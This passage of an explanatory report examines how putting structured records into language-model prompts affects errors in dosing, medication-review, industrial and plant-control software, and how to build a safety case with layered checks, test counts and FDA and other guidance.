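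The drug and patient identifier checks described earlier have to catch a wrong record. To catch omissions, the list of required facts for Drug A could consist of the three limits and the status of the renal field.

Misleading prose, such as "usually well tolerated at 60 mg", is harder for code to detect. A second model might check it, but models are unreliable at checking claims against data. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on whether a database supported a claim, contradicted it or could not settle it, and more than half scored below 55 percent. The databases averaged 4.6 million records, so checking a sentence against Drug A's record should be much easier. But the models also had trouble recognizing when the data could not settle a claim, as would be the case with made-up advice to take Drug A with food.

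For a dosing schedule, the hospital can avoid the problem by displaying a fixed sentence instead of the model's prose. A pharmacist can write the sentence with blanks for the dose, the interval and the daily maximum, and code can fill in the numbers after the schedule has passed the checks.

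## Tests in medical and other safety-relevant software

Drug A is an invented example, and many of the error rates given so far come from questions about films, spreadsheets and motor races. Tests in domains where an error can injure someone are rarer, and they seldom use real cases. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only 5 percent of studies of language models in healthcare use data from real patients. Most of the results below come from tests on written cases, old records or simulations, done before anyone relied on the software at work.

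### An assistant for midwives in Zanzibar

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on an Android device, because internet access there is unreliable. The app searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents and adds the three closest matches to the prompt. A small model, Gemma 4 E4B, then writes an answer with citations. A wrong answer could lead to the wrong treatment for a mother or a newborn.

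Ren tested the model separately from the search by using oracle context, which consisted of guideline passages that contained specific, relevant information. Three models answered the same 2,989 questions with these passages. Gemma 4 E4B and Gemma 3n E4B were candidates for the app, while Qwen3.5-397B is far too large for a phone. Each model answered with three prompts. The first was basic, the second addressed the user as a clinician and asked for concrete treatment advice before any referral, and the third added the steps of a consultation.

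Contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations, but omissions and refusals did not. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers.

| Model | Basic prompt | Clinician prompt | Clinician prompt with consultation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.64 | 3.31 | 3.55 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 6.26 | 6.46 | 6.72 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.51 | 3.71 | 0.97 |

For the phone, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. The two small models' rates differed by more than 3 points with every prompt, and changing the prompt changed either model's rate by less than 1 point. Ren concludes that faithfulness is a property of the model. That conclusion is less convincing for Qwen, because adding the consultation steps lowered its rate by 2.7 points, almost as much as the gap between the small models.

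The rates are probably too low, because a hallucination detection model screened every answer and GPT-5 classified only those it had flagged. Ren also had GPT-5 check 50 unflagged answers in each condition, and extrapolating from these samples gave rates between 19.1 and 96.0 percent. The highest estimate was for Qwen with the third prompt, the combination with the lowest rate in the table. It implies that GPT-5 found a fault in about 48 of the 50 unflagged answers.

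Ren dismisses these estimates as a measure of answer length, because long answers contain sound advice that isn't in the three passages. But such advice is an unsupported addition by the study's own definition, and a midwife can't trace it to a guideline. The estimates also weaken the comparison between the small models. Ren says that Gemma 3n does worse on them with every prompt, but the paper's table gives 47.2 percent for Gemma 3n and 53.9 percent for Gemma 4 with the third prompt.

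#### The app with its own search

Ren then tested the whole app on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judged how many key facts from a reference answer each reply contained. With the clinician prompt, Gemma 4's replies contained 27.9 percent of these facts when it received the retrieved passages and 32.8 percent when it received none. About 16 percent of its replies were potentially harmful or worse, with or without the passages.

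Ren blames the small model, because a better search method found more relevant passages without improving the answers. But the passages were still poor, averaging 2.13 for the Kenyan cases on a relevance scale from 0 to 6. Finding out whether the model or the passages were at fault would require repeating those cases with the right passages in the prompt.

The average also does not show the most serious errors. With the clinician prompt, Gemma 3n gave more of the key facts than Gemma 4 (35.1 percent), but the judge marked 11 of its 312 answers as dangerous, compared with one for Gemma 4. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed these answers and agreed with the judge on about ten of the 11, but did not consider Gemma 4's answer dangerous. One of Gemma 3n's answers gave the penicillin dose for syphilis as 250,000 units, when the correct dose is 2.4 million. Ren chose Gemma 4 for the app, but a developer who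 looked only at key facts would have chosen Gemma 3n. No clinician has confirmed the judge's or Claude's assessments, and a planned field test did not take place, so nobody knows how the app performs in clinics.

#### What carries over to records

These percentages should not be applied to structured records. A guideline passage is longer and less regular than the record of Drug A, and a program can check a dose against a field in a record, whereas Ren needed models to judge prose. Software also largely avoids the search problem when it fetches a record by its identifier. In Ren's test, the search for a question about "severe nausea" in pregnancy returned a passage that named suitable drugs. When the question used the medical term "hyperemesis gravidarum" instead, the search returned a definition and a student exercise, and the answer recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one.

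The effect of the clinician prompt probably carries over. With that prompt, Gemma 4 merely referred the user elsewhere in 3.2 percent of Kenyan cases, down from 32.7 percent. In the test with oracle context, the same prompt raised the number of answers with unsupported additions from 28 to 55. A developer who tells a model to be more helpful about Drug A could likewise get fewer referrals but more unsupported additions.

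### Coded records of NHS patients

Normand and colleagues tested a system meant to help with medication reviews, in which a clinician checks whether a patient's prescriptions are still safe. They gave gpt-oss-120b the structured records of 277 real adult patients in north-west England. Each record listed coded diagnoses, prescriptions and test results in date order, with no free-text notes. The model had no drug database to consult. An experienced clinician then judged each problem the model reported and each change it proposed.

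The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71. But it named all the problems correctly for only 121 of the 206, and it also proposed the right change for only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9 percent.

The study had no condition without the record, because there would have been nothing to review. It therefore can't show how much the data helped, only what went wrong when the model had them. Of the 178 failures the researchers counted, only 25 were factual. In one, the model claimed that Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, contained the blood thinner clopidogrel. A drug record in the prompt might prevent errors of this kind, but that would remove at most about one failure in seven.

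Most failures came from applying correct facts badly. One patient had two prescriptions for ramipril, 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, and the model recommended stopping the smaller one as a duplicate. Both were intentional, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. In another case, a frail woman of 80 had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. The coded records did not include the purpose of a prescription or the goals of a patient's care, and a field for either might have helped.

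The clinician also rated the harm that could follow if someone acted on the faulty advice without checking it: none in 48.3 percent of cases, mild in 43.5 percent and moderate in 7.5 percent. One recommendation, to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm. These percentages fit the 147 patients without a fully correct output much better than they fit the number of failures, which the paper gives as the base. If the base is those 147 patients, the advice could have caused moderate or severe harm to 12 patients, about 4 percent of all those tested. The rate in ordinary practice could be quite different, because the researchers deliberately included many complex cases.

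Even the 46.9 percent may be too high, because the clinician saw the model's output before forming a judgment, which makes agreement more likely. The model also changed its answers between runs. When it initially found no problem in a record, it found none again in only 62.9 percent of repeated runs on that record.

### Medication lists that code could produce

When a patient moves between hospitals or goes home, staff have to find out which drugs the patient is currently taking. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) tested whether models can extract a list of these drugs from records in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. The 200 patients were synthetic and had between one and 16 active drugs. Pator wrote each patient's prescriptions in four ways and told the models to return the drugs with the status "active". The table gives the number of patients for whom each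 model returned a perfect list.

| Model | JSON | Table | Prose | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 75 | 64 | 66 | 61 |
| Mistral 7B | 87 | 122 | 153 | 112 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 138 | 147 | 173 | 144 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 196 | 194 | 197 | 174 |

A fifth model, BioMistral 7B, had extra training on medical text but none in following instructions, and produced no usable lists.

Pator recommends prose for small models and JSON for the largest, based on average F1 scores. In the prose version, code had already sorted the prescriptions and put the active ones first under a heading, which was most of the task. This sorting, rather than the prose, may explain most of the advantage. The evidence for JSON in the largest model is also weak. Llama 3.3 70B had three imperfect results with prose, all of them replies that the scoring program could not parse, which constrained decoding might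 have prevented. With JSON, the program could parse every reply, but four lists lacked at least one drug.

The models omitted drugs more often than they invented them. Precision exceeded recall in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and format (the paper says all 20, but five are ties). Smaller models left out many more drugs when a patient had more than about seven to ten. An omission could send a patient home without a treatment they need, and patients with long medication lists are already the most at risk of such mistakes.

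The correct answers in this test came from a filter on the status field. A hospital could run the same filter and get lists as accurate as the record, so it has no reason to give this task to a model. Microsoft's system for shift logs follows the same principle.

### Removing the data from the prompt

Researchers can test whether an improvement comes from the structured data by running the same model with and without them. Rai, Bhandary and colleagues state in *A Layered Approach to Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs* that combining prompts, retrieval and human review reduces hallucinations in clinical software, but their conference abstract gives neither an error rate nor any comparison.

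*RxEval* (2026), a benchmark of prescribing decisions, tested GPT-5-Mini with and without the patient's profile, which includes allergies and chronic conditions. The F1 score was 71.3 with the profile in the prompt and 62.9 without it. Since the model was the same in both tests, the gain of 8.4 points came from the data. Even with the complete prompt, only 42.7 percent of the answers matched the reference exactly. These scores don't measure how many dangerous prescriptions the profile prevented.

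One worked case provides some direct evidence that drug data in the prompt can prevent a dangerous choice. In *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026), one model proposes drugs and another criticizes the proposal. The prompt included entries from DrugBank, a database of drugs and their interactions. When the researchers removed these entries, the models no longer made two safety corrections. This suggests that the models had relied on the data rather than memory for these corrections, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

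The evidence on harmful advice to patients is weaker. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* compares instructions that Llama 3.1 8B wrote with and without retrieved text. Retrieval made them more complete, raising the combined rating from 4.94 to 5.94 (p = 0.04). The rating for harmful or incorrect content fell from 2.41 to 1.98, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). ChatGPT-4.0 without retrieval scored 1.64, so a stronger model may reduce such content at least as much as retrieval.

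Sometimes a model does worse with the data than code does. The baseline for drug recommendation in *PACE-RAG* (2026) is a program that copies the patient's previous drugs. Its F1 was 80.1 on one dataset and 40.6 on MIMIC-IV, a collection of US hospital records. When a model revised the copied list using the patient's current record, the scores fell to 78.0 and 34.6. The copying program's higher F1 doesn't necessarily make it safer, because it will never stop a drug that has become dangerous.

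A similar result comes from industrial maintenance, where a wrong answer could send an engineer to the wrong part of a turbine. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, used multiple-choice questions about which sensor readings reveal which machine faults. They had 2,133 solved questions and tried several ways of using them to answer 534 new ones:

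| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with no examples | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a few solved examples in the prompt | 54.5% |
| Search program without a language model | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on the solved questions | 88.0% |

The solved questions contained useful information, but the model gained nothing from seeing a few of them in its prompt. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the search program could use all 2,133 questions and compared each answer option separately. Much of the improvement may have come from similarities between the old and new questions. When the researchers shuffled the answer options and made other small changes, the fine-tuned model's score fell to 43.1 percent and the search program's to 29.2 percent.

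### Faults in a simulated chemical plant

A model that controls equipment can do harm even if no one reads its answer. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested models as assistants to the operators of a simulated plant with a reactor and a distillation column. In 20 scenarios, the plant had one or more faults, such as a failed pump or a leaking tank. The prompt contained measurements, alarms, a ranked list of likely faults, and facts from a graph that linked equipment to symptoms, limits and possible remedies. The model could reply with up to three commands, for example to start a standby pump.

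Code rejected any command that was not on the permitted list or was out of range. Separate safety interlocks, which the model could not override, shut the plant down when pressures or levels became dangerous. The main outcome was the number of scenarios that ended in a plant stop. The study assumes that a stop costs $20,000, but a stop usually means that the protection worked. The results therefore provide little evidence about the risk of an explosion or a toxic release.

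Without any model, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table gives the number of stops with four models and different checks on their commands.

| Model | No further check | Second model as judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

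For the three larger models, nearly all the improvement appeared before Vyas and Mercangöz added further checks. It came from some combination of the data, the model and the fault-diagnosis code, but their effects can't be separated with this study design. The researchers ran each combination only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops mean little.

The rules seem to have helped Llama 3.2 3B a great deal, but probably not by blocking bad commands. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model without further checks issued no command, so there was nothing to block. With the rules, it started the standby pump. That version of the system also required the model to cite its evidence, gave it feedback on rejected proposals and used a model to plan, any of which may have led it to act.

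In a small extra test, the researchers repeated six scenarios in which GPT-5 nano had failed, varying the information in the prompt and sometimes removing the graph. With the graph, between zero and four of 12 runs avoided a stop, depending on what else was in the prompt. Without it, none of eight did. The numbers are too small, and the conditions too different, to show that the graph helped. In several runs, the models kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a tank that was already draining, even though the prompt included the tank's level.

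A wrong command can also be worse than none. In an earlier round of tests, GPT-5 nano responded to a leak in that tank by lowering the target level, which drained the tank even faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no model intervened. With the simulation check, the system chose commands that kept enough liquid in the tank until the leak ended.

The simulation was an exact copy of the plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the system decided, neither of which would be true with a real plant. Qwen3 8B with both rules and simulation averaged 398 seconds per decision. After one of the pump failures, the plant stops in about seven minutes, so a correct command could easily arrive too late.

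### People working with the model

In most medical software, a professional sees the model's advice before anyone acts on it. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* reports a test of this arrangement with pharmacists, using 40 written cases that contained 90 medication errors and other drug-related problems. Pharmacists who used a model identified problems 32 percent more accurately than pharmacists working alone, but they still missed about a third of the problems that could have caused serious harm. The cases were ordinary text rather than structured records, and no real patients were involved.

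Results from routine care are harder to find. Normand and colleagues summarize a trial by Korom and colleagues in which 15 clinics in Nairobi used a tool based on GPT-4o within their patient-record software. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but patients' reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly between the groups.

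These are relative reductions in all errors of a given type, so they do not show whether the most dangerous errors became rarer. They also do not show what the records contributed. The tool may have helped because it could use the patient's data, because of GPT-4o's medical knowledge, or because a second opinion made clinicians reconsider. A trial could isolate the effect of the data by adding a third group of clinicians whose tool runs the same model but cannot read the records.

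## What a safety case can claim for data in the prompt

Before a hospital lets nurses use the Drug A software, someone has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. In industries such as rail and nuclear power, engineers set out that reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim should be specific enough for evidence to support or undermine it, such as "Nurses on adult wards can use the software to find the dosing limits in the formulary" rather than "The model is safe."

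### The argument that fails

Data in the prompt suggest a simple safety case:

1. The record of Drug A is correct.
2. The model receives the record in its prompt.
3. Therefore the model's reply is correct.

The conclusion needs another premise, that a model's reply always agrees with the data in its prompt. That premise is false, because the data are only a soft constraint. A developer can replace "always" with a measured error rate, but the safety case then also has to explain what happens to the wrong replies. It needs at least five claims, each with its own evidence:

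| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The record is correct and current | Review dates; comparison with the manufacturer's leaflet |
| The prompt contains the record for this drug and patient | Tests of the identifier checks |
| The model rarely misstates or omits what the record contains | Tests on realistic questions |
| Code catches most of the remaining errors | Tests with planted errors |
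| The nurse catches some of the errors that pass the code | Trials with nurses and planted errors |

Data in the prompt bear directly only on the third claim.

### Multiplying the error rates

Suppose, with invented rates, that the model misstates the record in 1 percent of answers, the code misses 5 percent of those errors, and the nurse misses half of the rest:

```
P(error gets through) = P(model errs)
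                      × P(code misses it | model errs)
                      × P(nurse misses it | code misses it)
                      = 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.50
                      = 0.00025
```

That is 0.025 percent, or 25 in 100,000 answers. A hospital that requests 200 schedules a day would act on about 18 wrong ones a year.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much the data reduce errors. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o answered about 42 percent of dose questions wrongly from memory. If the formula uses that rate instead of 1 percent, with the same two checks, about 1,050 in 100,000 answers would be wrong and pass both checks. A safety case can therefore claim that the data greatly reduce errors, if the developer has measured the error rate with and without them.

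### Errors with a shared cause

The formula is correct only if the second and third rates apply to the errors that reach each check. Developers usually measure the rates separately and multiply them, which assumes that the checks fail independently, but they may not. An error that passes the code often looks plausible, such as 20 mg every six hours, and a nurse is likely to miss it for the same reason. If she misses 90 percent of such errors instead of half, 45 in 100,000 get through.

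A wrong record is worse because it can make all the checks fail at once. Suppose one answer in 1,000 relies on a record with an outdated limit. The model repeats the limit, the code approves the reply because it matches the record, and the nurse looks up the source and finds the same limit.

| Assumption | Wrong answers that get through, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Checks fail independently | 25 |
| Nurse misses 90% of the errors that pass the code | 45 |
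| Checks fail independently, but 1 answer in 1,000 uses a wrong record | 125 |
| The same, with code that catches every misstatement | 100 |

In the last two rows, the wrong records account for 100 of the errors, so better checking code can remove at most a fifth of the total. Money spent on reviewing the formulary would prevent more errors. Taking the code's limits from a second source would also help, as long as that source was not a copy of the first.

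Shared causes can also come from the design. If the developer assumes that `max_daily_dose_mg` refers to a calendar day when the pharmacist meant any 24-hour period, the prompt, the checking code and the label on the nurse's screen may all contain the same mistake.

### Using a second model as a judge

In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) examine a safety argument that relies on one model to check another. They argue that the method used to improve a model's output, such as retrieval or a knowledge graph, matters less than the evidence that errors will be caught. A graph has to be complete, current and correct, which is hard to guarantee, and mistakes in it can pass into the model's output. They add that developers often use language models to extract the graph from documents. This creates another shared cause of error, because if a model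 misreads a leaflet, the software could check every later answer against that mistake.

Their example is an imaginary clinic that assesses patients before surgery. One model, in the role of an anesthetist, reads the patient's record and writes a summary of the risks. Other models write similar summaries as specialists, for example in cardiology. A judge model then compares the anesthetist's summary with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100:

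| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of the specialist's risks that the anesthetist also lists | 30 |
| Critical items | 30 |
| Correctness and specificity | 20 |
| Order of priority | 10 |
| Agreement on actions | 10 |

If the anesthetist model misses a major risk that the specialist found, it can earn at most 40 percent of the points for critical items. With that penalty alone, a summary that missed one major risk out of ten but was otherwise perfect could still score 79 (27 + 12 + 20 + 10 + 10), which counts as medium agreement. The researchers therefore cap the total at 69 when a major risk is missed and send those cases to a person.

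The limit works only if the specialist model detects the risk. Clegg and colleagues give the example of bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to oxygen for years. High oxygen levels during an anesthetic can then cause severe and often fatal lung damage. If both models miss an old mention of bleomycin in the record, their summaries agree and the score can be high.

The score is also hard to trust. When the model was asked how it calculated the first part, its output gave the formula as matched risks divided by total risks, but the prompt it had generated for the judge did not state this clearly. The prompt also included an instruction to "penalise" inaccuracies without specifying by how much. Clegg and colleagues conclude that such metrics need explicit definitions, traceable evidence and calculations done by code. Their paper shows how the argument can fail, but it reports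 no error rates, so it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

They also regard omission as unsolved, because they think the only way to find a missing fact is to compare the output with the source by hand. This seems too pessimistic for short structured records, where code can check a reply against a list of required fields. Their view is fair for a patient's full history, where nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter.

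### How many tests are enough

A developer who runs many tests and finds no errors still can't claim an error rate of zero. The *rule of three* gives the highest rate that such a result leaves plausible. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the upper limit of a 95 percent bound:

```
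(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n        (for small p)
```

| Tests without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Clegg and colleagues mention a radiology system in which retrieval reduced invented suggestions about contrast doses from 8 percent to 0. If a test like that had 100 cases, the upper bound on the error rate under the rule of three would still be 3 percent. A single error in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent.

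The hospital would need 12,000 clean tests of the whole system, including the nurses, to support the figure of 25 in 100,000 directly. Testing each part separately requires far fewer tests. About 300 clean replies support a model error rate below 1 percent, and catching all of 60 planted errors supports a miss rate below 5 percent for the code. But the developer then has to multiply the rates, which again assumes that they are independent. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the model makes.

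The rule requires independent and representative tests. Kate and colleagues, for example, built 1,298 questions from 50 templates. If all questions from a template tended to pass or fail together, 3,000 questions from 50 templates would count as little more than 50 tests, and the bound would be about 6 percent. Under greedy decoding, running the same prompt 3,000 times counts as one test. A representative set has to include rare drugs, empty fields and pairs such as Drug A and Drug A XR in realistic proportions.

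The scoring has to be accurate too. If the scoring program detects only 80 percent of errors, 3,000 tests with no detected errors support an upper bound of 0.125 percent on the error rate.

### When the system changes

Test results apply to the system tested. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists ways a device built on generative AI can change: a new underlying model, new prompts, a different retrieval strategy, different guardrails or a new user interface. Any of these could alter the error rate, and so could a new data format, as in the tests by Kutschka and Geiger.

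After such a change, the old 3,000 tests still give some reason to expect good results, but they no longer support a bound of 0.1 percent. The developer has to run them again, which is expensive if pharmacists score the replies but inexpensive if a program does. The developer also has to revise the planted errors, because a new model may make different mistakes.

Evidence about the checking code still holds when the model changes. Code that rejects every schedule above 60 mg a day does so whichever model proposed the schedule. A new data format can break the check, for example if the formulary starts to store doses in micrograms and the code continues to read them as milligrams.

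### What official guidance requires

IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels. At the lowest level, a safety function that has to act more than once a year must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. In the example with 200 schedules a day, the model makes two errors a day and the code misses one every ten days. If every missed error were dangerous, the code would fail about 400 times too often for the lowest level. To reach that level, the code could miss no more than about one error in 8,300.

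This comparison gives only a sense of scale. Medical software usually follows other standards, and many wrong schedules would do no harm. The standard also sets requirements for how developers design and verify software, and a low measured failure rate does not replace them.

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 29, explains which software falls outside the legal definition of a device. Among other conditions, the software must support the judgment of a health professional, such as a nurse, who can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not rely primarily on the software. Several of the recommendations bear directly on data in the prompt:

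- The software should keep its sources up to date, display them prominently and let the user find current information. For Drug A, that means showing the name of the formulary and the review date.
- The output should tell the user about missing, corrupted or unexpected input. An empty renal field should therefore appear on the screen.
- The user should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. A displayed calculation, such as 20 × 3 = 60 mg, does this better than a model's explanation, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

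Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition on independent review, because the user is unlikely to have time for such a review. The FDA warns that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure, though its guidance cites only a 2004 conference paper as support. The invented assumption that a nurse catches half of the remaining errors would be especially doubtful in an emergency.

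Software that gives a specific treatment directive also falls outside the exemption, although the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Drug A's record permits at least two schedules, so software that displayed only "20 mg every eight hours" might count as a device. A list of the permitted schedules would fit the guidance better.

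The guidance determines which software the FDA regulates as a device, so meeting its criteria doesn't prove that the software is safe. A hospital that uses exempt software may have a greater need for its own safety case, because the FDA will not have reviewed the evidence.

Rules specific to generative AI are still at an early stage. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that outlines a way to assess risk on two axes, the device's autonomy and the harm a wrong output could cause. The agency asked for comments by October 19. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is not draft guidance and sets no current requirements. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device now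 on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so developers have no approved product on which to model their safety case.

Two ideas in the discussion paper would affect the evidence for a dosing application. A model's developer could submit a file about its general model to the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this would not authorize any medical use, and that each device's maker would still have to demonstrate safety independently. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's summary. The hospital in the example would produce 12,000 schedules in 60 days, but these would count as tests only if someone checked every one. A lack of complaints is weak evidence, because nurses won't report wrong doses they don't notice.

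### Whether model output can carry a safety function

One position is that layered evidence can be enough when a wrong answer would do little harm. If the software only helps staff find the right page of the formulary, a few wrong results in 1,000 may be tolerable, and a few thousand tests can demonstrate a rate that low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, who would benefit from lighter requirements for low-risk uses, but the principle is reasonable.

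It is harder to classify a use as low-severity when the severity of an error depends on the patient. Clegg and colleagues point out that where an error occurs can matter as much as its type. Leaving out an old cancer drug may be harmless in a summary for a skin clinic and fatal in one for an anesthetist. A developer who classifies a use as low-severity therefore has to consider the patient an error could harm most, among those who might reasonably be involved.

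The opposing position is that no protection against harm should depend on the model's output being right. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other US and foreign agencies take this view of systems that control physical equipment, such as those in power plants and waterworks, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. It also recommends that operators set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation. The guidance is voluntary and does not cover dosing software, but its reasons apply there too.

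The two sides differ mainly on how low an error rate developers can demonstrate. Demonstrating a rate of one in a million would require about three million tests without an error, repeated for each new version of the model. This favors the stricter position for high-severity uses, at least where code can do the same job. Code can enforce the limits for Drug A, so there is little reason to let a patient's safety depend on whether the model reads them correctly.

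Even then, the model may still affect safety. If a nurse asks about a patient with kidney disease and the model interprets this as a request for the maximum dose, the code will copy the usual limits correctly but display them in answer to the wrong question. The software can prevent this by having the nurse select the patient, the drug and the type of question from lists. If code also writes the answer, the model only supplies optional background, and the safety case for the dose no longer needs to make any claim about the data in the model's prompt.
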